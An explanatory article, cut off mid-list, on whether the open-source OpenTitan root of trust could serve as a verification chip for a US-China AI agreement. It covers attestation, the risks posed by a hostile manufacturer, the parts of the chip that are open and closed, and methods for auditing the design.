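# Could an open-source RISC-V root of trust serve both the United States and China as a verification chip?

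## What a verification chip does and why its maker matters

A verification chip is a small processor in or beside computing hardware that gives another party evidence about what that hardware has been doing. Researchers have proposed using such chips to check compliance with international agreements on artificial intelligence, including a possible one between the United States and China. Building and running large AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that governments can control these specialised chips more easily than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects.

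A government can learn little about AI computing by watching data centres from outside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite images can distinguish an AI data centre from another kind, and no image shows what the machines inside are computing. Inspectors can enter and count the machines, but the world already has millions of AI chips, too many for any inspectorate to keep revisiting. A chip that sends reports over a network would fill part of this gap, provided the government reading the reports can believe them.

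That depends a good deal on who makes the chip, since neither government would readily trust a chip the other controlled. One proposed answer is to start from a published design, and a frequent candidate is OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security microcontroller whose processor core uses RISC-V. RISC-V is an instruction set, the specification of the commands a processor understands. Anyone may implement it, and China has invested heavily in doing so. Both governments could read the same design, and each could have the chip made in its own factories.

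### From power-on to signed report

Every chain of security checks in a computer must begin with something that nothing else checks. This is the root of trust, a small piece of hardware and fixed code that all the other checks assume works correctly. It may be a separate chip or a block inside a larger one. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) names two open-source examples already in commercial use: Caliptra, which goes into data-centre processors, and OpenTitan, which ships in Chromebook laptops.

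Suppose an AI server in a Chinese data centre falls under an agreement, and an American agency has the right to check it. In arms control terms, China is the prover, the party whose compliance is in question, and the agency acts for the verifier, the party that checks. A verification chip containing a root of trust sits beside the server's AI chips. A technician switches the server on.

The verification chip starts by running code in read-only memory (ROM), which the factory wrote into the silicon and no later update can change. This code fetches the next piece of software, a bootloader, and checks its digital signature. Whoever approved the bootloader signed it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. The bootloader runs only if the signature is valid, and it then makes the same check on the software that comes after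 it. This process, called secure boot, keeps out software that the holder of the signing key did not approve, but it does not show an outsider which software ran.

Measured boot supplies the record. Before each stage hands over control, it computes a hash of the next stage, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software does. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on remote attestation. It gives the example of a machine with a ROM, a bootloader and an operating-system kernel. The ROM measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the final report contains both measurements. The bootloader must not be able to change the entry about itself, so the ROM either signs that entry or stores it where the bootloader cannot tamper with it.

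The American agency also needs a reason to believe that the report came from this particular chip, which means the chip needs a key that no other device has. A common method mixes a secret unique to the chip with measurements of the chip's own state. A page of the project's documentation, OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, gives this recipe, in slightly simplified notation:

    CreatorRootKey = Derive(RootKey, HardwareRevisionSecret, RomHash,
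                            HealthState, DeviceIdentifier, SoftwareBindingValue)

RootKey is a secret that the maker loads into the chip at manufacture, and HardwareRevisionSecret is one that the maker builds into the circuits. The remaining inputs are a hash of the ROM, the chip's life-cycle and debug state, a device identifier, and a value that depends on the software. If the ROM is altered, the chip derives a different key and can no longer produce the signature that the agency expects. According to a companion page, OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the root key and all keys derived from it are kept in a hardware block that software cannot read.

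The last step is attestation, a signed statement by the device about the software and configuration it is running. The agency sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number, and the chip signs its hashes together with the nonce. The agency confirms that the reply contains the nonce it just sent, which rules out a replay of an old report. It checks the signature against the chip's public key, and it checks a certificate in which the maker declares that this key belongs to a genuine chip. Then it compares the hashes with those of the software that the two governments agreed on. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a scheme in which the maker's certificate itself carries hashes of the ROM and the first updatable stage, along with a field showing whether the chip is in normal or debug operation.

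Attestation identifies only the software, so what the agency learns about AI depends on what the agreed software does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing the verification chip between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read the data and instructions passing in both directions. Its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, could then sign a claim that a certain model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the actual figure or anything else about the model. The agency would have grounds to accept the claim because its engineers had read the firmware and attestation had shown that the chip was running it.

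The ROM measured the bootloader, but no earlier stage measured the ROM. OpenTitan contains a circuit that hashes the ROM, but that circuit must then be trusted without evidence. Birkholz and colleagues use "roots of trust" for components that someone else, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for because no evidence exists about them. A bank checking that a partner's server is in good order can rely on the manufacturer's word. In the example, though, the manufacturer may be one of the two governments, or a company that one of them can compel.

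### What a hostile maker could do

Ordinary threat models do not cover this case. *Sanctum*, an academic design for secure boot and attestation, assumes an "honest-but-curious" manufacturer, according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024). Such a manufacturer may try to read the chip's secrets but will build the chip as designed. A government that wants to evade a treaty or spy on a rival has reason to have the chip built differently.

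If a Chinese firm makes the chip for the Chinese server, the American agency has to worry about forged reports. The simplest forgery requires no change to the chip's circuits. OpenTitan allows two methods of provisioning, the step in which a chip receives its secret keys and certificates. The chip can generate its secrets internally and release only the public part, or a machine in the factory can generate the secrets and inject them. With injection, a dishonest factory can keep a copy. Anyone with that copy can use an ordinary computer to sign the agency's fresh nonce along with the hashes the agency expects, producing a false report with a valid signature while the real server runs something else.

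Generating the key inside the chip prevents that theft if the chip works as claimed. The maker could still issue a certificate for a key that never belonged to a real chip, which is why Birkholz and colleagues warn that the path from the chip to the certificate needs protection. A maker could also alter the circuits so that the chip reports the approved hash no matter what it runs.

More frequent checking does not help much against a copied key. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", cryptographic challenges every few seconds that would leave a prover little time to remove and modify a chip, but the method assumes that the prover has no copy of the chip's key. Location checks have the same weakness. Some proposals estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer servers at known places, but Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the chip's private key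 can fake its location. A second machine placed where the chip should be could answer using the extracted key.

If an American firm makes the chip, the agency worries less about forgery, but the Chinese operator has to worry that the chip will leak its secrets. In the design of Petrie and colleagues, the verification chip has access to everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, which in a government data centre might include the weights of an unreleased model or the contents of military work. Encryption and firmware that releases only the agreed claims are meant to protect this data, but a hidden circuit could bypass both. States have resisted verification that would have exposed much less. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein's obstruction of United Nations weapons inspectors, which they attribute to fear that inspections would reveal how the regime protected itself.

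The Chinese operator might also lose the use of the machines. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the verification chip could require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrived. They also discuss operating licences that expire. These tools are meant to enforce an agreement, but a maker who could trigger them secretly could shut down a rival's computing. The proposed enclosure would erase the chip's keys if it detected physical tampering, and could optionally destroy the AI chip as well. The tamper response would be separate from the processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but this precaution only works if the factory builds the chip as designed. A chip that could only monitor and report, not block anything, would give a hostile maker less ability to shut down the machines, though it would still have access to the information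 needed for its reports.

The verifier therefore worries that the chip could forge reports in the prover's favor, while the prover worries that it could leak secrets to the verifier. If the prover manufactures the chip, the fear of spying goes away but the fear of forgery remains, and the reverse is true if the verifier manufactures it. Under a mutual agreement, each government is prover for its own machines and verifier for the other's, so each worries about spying on its own servers and forgery on the other's. A neutral manufacturer might satisfy both, but Petrie and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find or create a third party that all major powers would trust with such authority. They conclude that the design would have to be fully open source and open to audit.

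### What "open source" can refer to

A chip has several layers, and its maker can publish some and keep others secret, so readers learn little from the word "open" unless they know which layers it covers.

| Layer | What it is | What publication makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The specification of the commands a processor understands | Anyone can design a compatible processor or write software for one |
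| RTL (register-transfer level) | The human-readable code that describes the chip's logic | Reviewers can search the logic for mistakes and hidden functions |
| Physical layout | The arrangement of transistors and wires for one factory's process | Inspectors have a reference to compare with a real chip |
| Finished chip | The object that leaves the factory | Nothing; someone has to examine the chip itself |
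| Firmware | The low-level software that runs on the chip, part of it permanent | Reviewers can read it, compile it and compare its hash with the one in the chip's report |
| Keys | The secret numbers behind the chip's signatures | Nothing good; a published private key lets anyone forge reports |

A processor can use an open instruction set without having an open design. RISC-V specifies what the instruction to add two numbers must do, but not the circuit that does the adding, so a company can sell a RISC-V processor while keeping all of its RTL secret. China's commitment to RISC-V therefore gives the two countries a common instruction set for software and a shared pool of engineering skill, but it doesn't let either country inspect the other's chips. OpenTitan matters to this proposal because its RTL and firmware are open as well as its instruction set.

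Publishing those two layers lets reviewers look for flaws before production. This matters because, as MacDonald and colleagues stress, a flaw in the RTL or the ROM stays in every chip the factory has made. To turn the RTL into a layout, engineers still need a process design kit, the set of files a factory supplies for its own production process, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The factory may then make a chip that differs from the layout. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip, and doubt that advanced chips can be verified at all unless the parties build them cooperatively. Inspecting a root of trust is more realistic because it is far smaller and can be made with an older, coarser process.

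Even an open design must keep its keys secret. In OpenTitan, the maker supplies both RootKey and the secret value built into the circuits, which is added before the finished layout goes to the factory. Two governments could agree on every published file and still have to settle who loads the secrets, who watches, and whose signature certifies the result. An inspector comparing a finished chip with the public design should also expect at least one difference, because the maker deliberately adds the secret value to the circuits.

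OpenTitan gives a chip's owner some independence from the chip's maker. The project's stated guarantees include the owner's right to set up its own system of certificates after taking possession. This helps a prover that does not want its daily operations to depend on a foreign company's signature. It does little for the verifier, who needs to know whether the hardware is genuine and must still rely on the maker for that assurance.

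### The proposal and its three routes

Scher and Thiergart say their report can be read as an answer to how Washington and Beijing could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement on AI. They expect that a high-performance processor trusted by both sides would be hard to design, and they cite OpenTitan as limited precedent. They note that open processors are far slower than AI chips. This matters less for a verification chip, which works alongside the AI chip and does not have to match its speed. They estimate that it would take one to three years to develop a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure for existing chips or servers. If the security has to be built into new AI chips, they estimate two to five years, including the time for those chips to spread through the world's stock.

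The fullest treatment of how rival states might come to trust a design is by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They set out three routes:

- Take an existing design, perhaps with modifications, and subject it to international review.
- Design a new one together, with each choice justified to the other side as the work proceeds.
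- Use redundant designs, for instance two security processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match.

The OpenTitan idea fits most naturally with the first route. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security chips would be good enough for this route, since companies design them to resist weaker adversaries, work under pressure to ship, and often entangle the chips with other proprietary parts. They see more promise in non-profit open-source work, such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and the operating-system kernel seL4. But they worry that someone may have planted a subtle weakness at the design stage that later reviewers would miss, and that a sufficiently suspicious state might accept only a new joint design. They expect checking an existing design to work fairly well for logic and firmware but badly for physical tamper protection, because formal methods are much less useful there.

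So far, the idea belongs to researchers. ARIA, a research funding agency of the British government, commissioned the report by Aarne and Petrie, but that does not amount to adopting its proposals. They treat the political will for international mechanisms of this kind as uncertain, and in setting out the three routes they cite no government that has endorsed a shared root of trust.

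## What OpenTitan contains and how much of it is public

OpenTitan is a library of published chip designs and the firmware that runs on them. Google launched it in 2018 with lowRISC, the British non-profit that maintains it, according to OpenTitan's history. Engineers can assemble the designs into several complete products, which the project names after teas. Earl Grey, a stand-alone security chip, is the furthest along and the closest to the verification chip described above.

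### The parts of Earl Grey

The processor is Ibex, a small 32-bit RISC-V core that runs at 100 megahertz. It executes the boot code and all later firmware, so every attestation depends on Ibex executing them correctly. According to OpenTitan's datasheet, the chip contains two copies of the core in "lockstep". Both execute the same instructions, and a mismatch triggers an alarm. This guards against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip with a voltage spike or a laser so that it skips an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. It does not protect against a dishonest manufacturer, because two copies of the same sabotaged core would behave identically and not trigger the alarm.

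Two other blocks compute the hashes for measured boot, and another encrypts data. A programmable accelerator called OTBN does the large-number arithmetic for digital signatures. The datasheet lists American algorithms such as AES and the P-256 signature curve, and a German-developed curve called Brainpool, but none of the ShangMi algorithms, China's national cryptographic standards.

The random number generator consists of an analogue circuit that produces electrical noise and digital blocks that check the noise for obvious faults, stretch it into a longer stream and distribute it around the chip. An attestation depends on this stream in two ways. If the chip generates its own secrets at manufacture, it draws them from this stream. ECDSA, a common signature scheme, also uses a new secret number, normally random, for every signature, and anyone who can predict that number can calculate the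 private key from a single signature.

The key manager is the hardware block that derives the chip's keys where software cannot access them. The root key is stored in two kilobytes of one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, where each bit can change only once. OTP memory also holds the public keys that the ROM uses to check signatures, and the chip's life-cycle state, which determines whether test and debug functions work. Because the bits cannot change back, nobody can return a finished chip to its factory test state.

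Sensors and internal checks report trouble to an alert handler. If an alert is serious enough, the chip stops working, a state that OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* compares to a "virtual" scrapping. This prevents a chip under attack from signing more reports, but the state is temporary.

### Two signers, creator and owner

OpenTitan divides authority over a chip between two parties. The silicon creator manufactures, packages and tests the chip and gives it its first identity. The silicon owner controls the chip in use and signs the firmware it runs in normal operation. OpenTitan's security model allows the creator to be a group, such as a design company, a fab, a packaging firm and a firm that loads the keys. One organisation can also be both creator and owner.

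When the chip starts, the ROM checks the creator's signature on ROM_EXT, the first software that can change after manufacture. ROM_EXT then checks the owner's signature on BL0, the bootloader that starts the rest of the owner's software. Each stage locks whatever later stages should not touch, and the chip cannot return to an earlier stage without a reset.

ROM_EXT also maintains the attestation certificates. As OpenTitan describes the current scheme, the factory-certified key signs a certificate for a second key, which depends on the hash of ROM_EXT. The second key signs a certificate for a third, which depends on the hash of BL0 and on the owner's settings. The chain common to all OpenTitan chips ends there. BL0 has to measure the next program itself, and OpenTitan leaves the format of any further certificate to the owner.

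On the Chinese server in the earlier example, the program that reports on AI computation would normally run after BL0. If the Chinese operator is the silicon owner, the operator's bootloader measures that program, so the American agency would have to read and approve the bootloader as well. The agency could then check the certificates for the approved bootloader's hash and rely on the bootloader to measure the reporting program correctly.

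A chip can change owners without its manufacturer's help. The draft protocol in OpenTitan's newer documentation works as follows:

1. The current owner signs an unlock command, which can name the next owner's public key or leave the chip open to any new owner.
2. The next owner writes its own keys and settings into a reserved page of flash memory, then loads its firmware.
3. The chip tries to start that firmware. If the firmware is not valid, the chip starts the old firmware under the old settings.
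4. If the new firmware works, the next owner signs an activation command, and the chip locks again.

Each command must contain a random number that the chip replaces after every successful command, so nobody can reuse an old command. An older description, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, adds that the chip generates a new owner secret during the transfer. The new owner's attestation key therefore differs from the previous owner's.

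Under an agreement, free transfer of ownership would be a problem because a new owner can replace the approved firmware. The certificates would reveal the change only after it had happened. To prevent a transfer, a manufacturer can fix the owner permanently, or an owner can restrict the unlock key to updates that keep the same owner.

### Powers that stay with the creator

A chip keeps the same creator even when its owner changes. The creator's most important lasting power is to sign new versions of ROM_EXT, which runs before the owner's software at every start and with the processor's highest privileges. Someone still has to load a new version onto the chip, and the owner can inspect the code and see its hash in the certificates. An owner who objects to a version can decline to install it but cannot write a replacement.

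The creator can also reopen a chip's debug functions to diagnose faults. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a secret token, different for each chip, that unlocks these functions on a device returned for repair. The hardware erases the owner's flash memory before unlocking them. Entering the debug state also changes the keys that the chip derives, so the creator cannot use debug access to impersonate the owner. A manufacturer can rule out this access by shipping the chip in a state called PROD_END, from which it cannot enter the debug state.

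The creator can endorse a new owner for an unlocked chip but cannot unlock a chip that already has an owner. If a failed transfer leaves a chip with no owner, only the party that set up that product line can recover it. The creator also runs the certificate authority or device register that outsiders use to check whether a chip is genuine, and can revoke a chip's certificate.

Anyone who can send a chip the scrap command can permanently disable everything on it except a port for reading its state. The command requires neither the owner's consent nor a secret token. It is intended for the end of a chip's life, but in a treaty setting, the data centre's operator could be among those able to send it.

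Since a recent change, Earl Grey reads its boot keys from OTP memory, which the factory fills separately for each product. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, a manufacturer can therefore install a customer's keys and let that customer act as the "effective" creator. A government could order chips whose ROM_EXT only it could sign, but the companies that made the chips would still have controlled the circuits and the loading of the secrets.

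### An inventory of public and closed parts

All the hardware designs, software libraries and tools in the project's repository carry the Apache 2.0 licence, according to OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Anyone inside or outside the project may copy, change, manufacture and sell the design, and may keep their own additions secret. A Chinese company therefore needs no copyright permission from lowRISC to make an OpenTitan chip, but the licence does not require that company, or an American one, to publish what it built.

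OpenTitan's *Open source silicon root of trust* reports that the repository and its companion for Ibex hold more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, the language of the RTL, in the design and its tests. Engineers can also load the design onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure, so either government could run and test the digital logic without involving a fab.

OpenTitan's public design stops at the RTL. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan*, a company that wants to build a chip also needs analogue designs, memories and power circuits from the fab, and vendor-specific software. These are proprietary to chip vendors and fabs, and usually closed. The table lists what each side contributes.

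| Part | What the project publishes | What the manufacturer adds or keeps closed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital logic, including Ibex, the cryptographic blocks and the key manager | RTL, documentation and tests | New secret constants, which replace the published defaults |
| Boot code and firmware | Source code for the ROM, ROM_EXT and a cryptographic library | Private signing keys and vendor-specific software |
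| Analogue blocks: noise source, clocks, voltage regulators, tamper sensors | A description of their functions and of their connections to the digital logic | The circuits themselves |
| Memories: flash, OTP and working memory | The logic that controls access and scrambles the data | The memory arrays |
| Cell library: the ready-made gates from which software builds the layout | Nothing | The fab's library |
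| Physical layout | Nothing for the production chip | The complete layout file |
| Factory testing and provisioning | The life-cycle states and an outline of how secrets enter the chip | Test programs, unlock tokens and the procedures of the secure facility |
| Certification papers and integration guides | General documentation | Detailed versions, which lowRISC gives to paying members |

The closed noise source is the most serious gap for attestation. A saboteur could replace it with a circuit that encrypts a counter and outputs the result. The output would pass the digital health checks because encrypted numbers look random, but anyone with the encryption key could predict every bit and work out any secret the chip generated for itself. Reviewers of the RTL would miss the sabotage because they would see only the digital blocks that receive the bits, which would be unaltered.

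The tamper sensors are in the same closed block as the noise source. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes the signals between this block and the rest of the chip, and gives Nuvoton, which makes Earl Grey, control over most of the protective measures. An outside reviewer can check how the public logic responds to an alarm, but whether an attack would set off the alarm depends on Nuvoton's circuits and settings.

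Even some public files have closed origins. When meisnere (2026) proposed a change to this block's files, *split ast os to power domains*, a lowRISC reviewer noticed that old typos had returned. The reviewer suggested that a closed-source generator had produced some of the code and that nobody had corrected the typos at their source. Outsiders can read this code, but they cannot regenerate it or check the tool that made it.

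The maker also changes more of the circuit than the one secret value mentioned earlier. The published RTL contains default random constants, and OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* tells the silicon creator to replace them with newly generated ones before manufacture. Some are the keys that scramble secret areas of OTP memory. The token that opens an unprogrammed chip for testing is also part of the logic and is the same in every chip. Two governments would therefore need to see these constants, or choose them together, before they could compare a chip with its design gate by gate.

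The second generation of the chip, Earl Grey 2, will not close these gaps. It replaces flash memory and fuses with resistive memory, and OpenTitan's datasheet leaves the error correction for this memory to the vendor. The root secrets and the firmware would then both be stored in a vendor's memory block.

The public part still matters because both governments can read the files that define which software may run, how the chip derives its keys and what goes into a certificate. But the closed parts determine whether the chip's secrets are actually secret and whether it detects an attack.

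### Production and related designs

Earl Grey went to the factory in mid-2023, according to Design & Reuse, a trade website. In May 2024 Nuvoton (2024), based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, announced that Google planned to use the chip in Chromebooks. Production began in February 2025. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), published on 4 March, announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale and that Google expected to start using the chip in its own data centres later that year.

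Neither Google's announcement nor OpenTitan's history names the fab or the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology. The process is probably an older one, because the chip includes flash memory, which OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* says may not be available on advanced nodes. An inspector would need to know the exact process, because the cell library, the layout and the chip's appearance under a microscope all depend on it.

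Ordinary buyers cannot easily get the chip. lowRISC describes the existing devices as "not open-market parts", although zeroRISC, a company run by one of OpenTitan's founders, has offered Earl Grey chips through an early-access programme with Nuvoton. Ran Klier, a product marketing director at Nuvoton, told The Stack in 2025 that OpenTitan was a long-term product and that open-market sales would require much more customer support. A government could take samples out of Chromebooks, but those chips would contain someone else's keys.

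Two other OpenTitan designs, Darjeeling and Peppermint, go inside larger chips. Rivos, which designs RISC-V server processors, has announced that it will use Darjeeling. Peppermint is for wearables and other small electronics, and work on it began with Sesame AI in August 2026, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026). Both designs still require trust in what a manufacturer adds. In Darjeeling, for example, the company building the larger chip connects its own noise source, and OpenTitan's datasheet allows that company to bypass the health checks, depending on the source.

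Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre processors, also sits inside a larger chip. MacDonald and colleagues describe three stages of firmware: a fixed ROM, a first changeable stage and a runtime program. The runtime program accepts more than 100 commands from the surrounding processor and can derive identities for the processor's other components. Caliptra built into an AI chip could therefore attest to that chip's firmware, while a separate Earl Grey chip would depend on what the AI chip sent it over a wire.

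Caliptra has the disadvantage of being built into the AI chip, so the same fab makes both on the same advanced process, where inspection is hardest. Neither government could make its own Caliptra unless it could also make the AI chip around it. Earl Grey is a separate chip, so a different and much less advanced fab could make it.

### What treaty use would require

Earl Grey cannot monitor what an AI chip is doing on its own. Its fastest general-purpose connections include a USB port that carries 12 megabits a second, while a modern AI chip can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, more than 100,000 times as much. Earl Grey also has only 128 kilobytes of main memory. For the traffic monitoring that Petrie and colleagues propose, it would need a much faster companion chip to read the data and reduce it to a few figures. Earl Grey could check the companion's firmware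 at startup and sign the result, but both governments would also have to trust the companion's hardware, for which OpenTitan offers no open design.

A treaty would also need a stronger defence against whoever holds the chip. OpenTitan's threat model includes fault injection and attempts to read secrets from power consumption, and the project aims for the highest grade of vulnerability testing in Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Such tests rate an attack by the time, skill and equipment it takes. But a state that owns the building housing the chips could practise on thousands of them for years, and no separate owner would notice if one went missing.

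Some of Earl Grey's defaults suit a laptop better than a hostile data centre. Most of the sensor block's protections switch off in deep sleep, and no sensor works without power, so an attacker could unplug the chip before opening it. A restart clears the temporary shutdown that follows a serious alert. This lets a laptop recover from a false alarm, but an inspector would want the next attestation to include a permanent record of the alert. Earl Grey's boot code partly meets this need, because it can log an analogue alarm in permanent memory and halt. The tamper-proof enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would have to be added separately.

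Different parties would also have to fill the two roles. OpenTitan is designed for an owner who wants its chip to report accurately, but a prover may want it to give false reports. If only the Chinese operator held the owner's keys, it could install any firmware, and the American agency would have to detect the change. If the agency held them, China would have to let a rival decide what ran inside its data centre. OpenTitan's documents suggest keeping the most important owner key offline and requiring several people to approve its use. The two governments could adapt this so that new firmware keys needed approval from both, though each could then block the other's urgent security fix.

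Earl Grey 2 might allow a similar arrangement for the creator. Its ROM normally requires two signatures on ROM_EXT, one conventional and one that should resist quantum computers. The designers wanted protection in case one method failed, but each government could hold one of the two keys. A setting in OTP memory can switch off the second check, so both governments would have to confirm that the factory had not done this. Earl Grey 2 also mixes a secret from the owner into its attestation keys, so a factory that kept a copy of the root key could not calculate them from that copy alone. A dishonest creator might still certify a false key, unless both governments recorded the real public key when the chip was installed.

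## How each side could audit the design

American and Chinese audit teams could download the same OpenTitan files. Both would look for exploitable mistakes and deliberately planted weaknesses, though most audit methods are better at finding mistakes.

### Simulation and its blind spots

Neither team could check hundreds of thousands of lines of RTL by reading alone. Engineers do much of their checking by simulation, in which software runs the design one clock cycle at a time and compares the results with those expected. To test the Ibex core, lowRISC generates random programs, runs each on the simulated core and on a reference model of RISC-V, and compares the two logs. These tests exercise over 90% of the code in OpenTitan's configuration of Ibex, though lowRISC does not yet consider the work finished.

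Simulation shows only how the chip behaves on the inputs tested. This is a serious limit if the auditor suspects a hardware trojan, a deliberate, hidden change that leaks information or alters the chip's behaviour. Random tests would almost certainly never trigger a trojan that activates only on one particular 128-bit number. Coverage reports help a little, because they list the lines that no test has run, which an auditor can then read more carefully.

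Ordinary tests check that a chip does what it should, but seldom whether it allows something it should not. The Hack@DAC and Hack@CHES competitions, whose organisers give contestants an OpenTitan design with deliberately inserted flaws, give some idea of what a wider search involves. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe attacking such designs with simulation, formal proof, searches for suspicious coding patterns, language models and automatically varied inputs. Different methods exposed different kinds of flaw, and the team reproduced each suspected flaw with a test or a formal trace before reporting it.

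### The Ibex proof

A formal proof covers every input within its assumptions, including inputs nobody thought to test. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) translated the official RISC-V specification from Sail, a language precise enough for software to process, into a circuit description. They loaded it alongside the processor's RTL in a model checker, a program that reasons about all the states a circuit can reach. They then proved that if the processor and the specification started in the same state, they would send the same reads and writes to memory in the same order. The proof uses induction to cover runs of any length. The checker shows that a property holds at the start, and that if it has held for the last few clock cycles, it must hold in the next one.

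Ploix and colleagues mainly studied CHERIoT-Ibex, a Microsoft version of Ibex with extra memory protection, and found about 30 bugs in it. They also checked ordinary Ibex and found two. One was more or less harmless. The other involved the rules that decide which parts of memory a program may use. If a program changed these rules with one particular kind of instruction, Ibex checked the next instruction against the old rules. They did not consider this a significant vulnerability, but it had gone undetected through extensive testing of a production-ready core.

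The first version of the proof needed a commercial model checker. In January 2026, lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* announced a version that runs entirely on open-source tools, so either government could rerun it without buying anything from the other's companies. The proof consists of about 900 properties and finishes in under 45 minutes on a good machine. lowRISC now includes it in the automatic checks on Ibex. Rerunning the proof matters because engineers sometimes undo their own fixes. YosysHQ's *Examples of bugs found by RISC-V Formal* describes developers who fixed a bug and later reintroduced it because someone had misread the standard.

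The proof gives a suspicious government more assurance than a good test record. If a trojan in Ibex changed what the processor wrote to memory after a secret trigger, the processor would no longer match the specification, and the proof would fail however rare the trigger was. A saboteur would have to hide the trojan in something the proof doesn't cover.

Ploix and colleagues did not prove the multiply and divide instructions correct. They switched off the optional bit-manipulation instructions, in which another group had found a bug, and assumed that the chip never entered debug mode. OX-FV, a hardware verification group at Oxford, listed multiplication and division in CHERIoT-Ibex among its research topics for 2026. lowRISC cautions that the proof applies to an exact configuration of Ibex, so auditors would need to confirm that the core in their chip matches it.

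The proof also does not cover timing. CHERIoT's *Meltdown-style vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a timing leak in CHERIoT-Ibex. The processor blocks a program from jumping to memory outside its own area, but only after fetching the contents of that memory. Some contents take one extra clock cycle to fetch, so a program that times its failed jumps can learn a little about memory it is not allowed to read, even though every read and write matches the specification.

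Finally, the proof covers only the Ibex processor core. The key manager, the signature accelerator and the debug controls are separate circuits that the RISC-V specification does not describe. To prove them correct, auditors would first have to write down precisely what each one should do.

### Tracking secrets through the circuit

An auditor can check some of these blocks without a full specification by testing whether a secret can reach a place where someone could read it. In information-flow tracking, a tool adds a marker bit to every signal in the design. The auditor sets the marker on a secret, such as the root key, and runs a simulation. The added logic then marks any signal that a marked signal might influence. If the marker reaches a wire that software can read, the design may leak the secret.

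Crude marking rules raise false alarms. Consider an AND gate, whose output *y* is 1 only if both inputs, *a* and *b*, are 1. If *a* is secret and *b* is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, so nothing leaks, but a crude rule marks the output anyway. A precise rule takes the actual values into account:

    marked(y) = marked(a)·marked(b) + marked(a)·b + a·marked(b)

Here · means "and" and + means "or". If *b* is unmarked and equal to 0, all three terms are 0, so the output stays unmarked.

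Precise rules need more logic, which slows the simulation. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a slowdown of about 144 times with the leading existing tool on a large processor. The paper's method starts with crude rules and makes them more precise only where they cause false alarms. Across the cores tested, which included Ibex, it reduced the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times.

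Because the tracking happens during simulation, it catches a leak only if a test triggers it. The auditor must also decide which flows are legitimate, since every signature depends on a private key. Even so, this analysis can add to ordinary testing. Rizzo and Oberg report in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust* that the security analysis tool Radix led to improvements that functional tests can miss in several OpenTitan blocks.

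### Attacks on finished chips

Someone has to attack real chips to find out how much information their power consumption leaks, or whether a laser pulse can make them skip an instruction, because the RTL doesn't show either. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has done this to both engineering samples and production chips of Earl Grey. According to its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, staff exposed the silicon by etching and milling, and located the important circuits by the faint light they emit. They tried to disturb the chip by injecting faults, and to extract keys through side channels, which are unintended signals such as power use. Their targets included Ibex, the memories, the signature accelerator and the other cryptographic blocks, and they assumed a very strong attacker with physical access to the chip.

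Fraunhofer AISEC calls OpenTitan's security model robust. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust* reports that the work led to "several hardening measures" that will benefit future chips. Neither account lists the weaknesses behind those measures or the effort each attack took. Fraunhofer also worked closely with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and joined the OpenTitan coalition as a testing partner in June 2026. A Chinese or American agency would probably want results from its own laboratory.

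Either side could get the testing tools fairly easily. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework* describes a public set of more than 230 tests, along with software to control common laboratory equipment. Special firmware on the chip signals exactly when a sensitive operation begins, so the tester knows when to fire a laser or start measuring. Engineers can run the tests on an FPGA before manufacture and again on the finished chip, which also has the analogue defences.

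A laboratory can prove that a chip has a weakness by attacking it successfully, but a failed attack shows only that the laboratory did not find a way in with the equipment and time it had. The result applies to other chips only if the fab made them alike.

### What AI agents found

Proofs and laboratory attacks need scarce specialists. MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir, a system of AI agents, to do part of the work. A general-purpose bug finder struggles with a root of trust because much of the code looks odd on purpose. OpenTitan's boot code checks some values twice and stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that a single disturbed bit cannot turn one into the other. An agent that does not know this may report the precaution as a mistake, or fail to notice where a precaution is missing. MacDonald and colleagues therefore give every agent that searches for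 or reviews flaws a short description of the threats that the project is meant to resist. The agents then work in stages:

1. One agent studies the project and summarises its boot stages, its trust boundaries and the deliberate oddities in its code. Other agents can ask it questions later.
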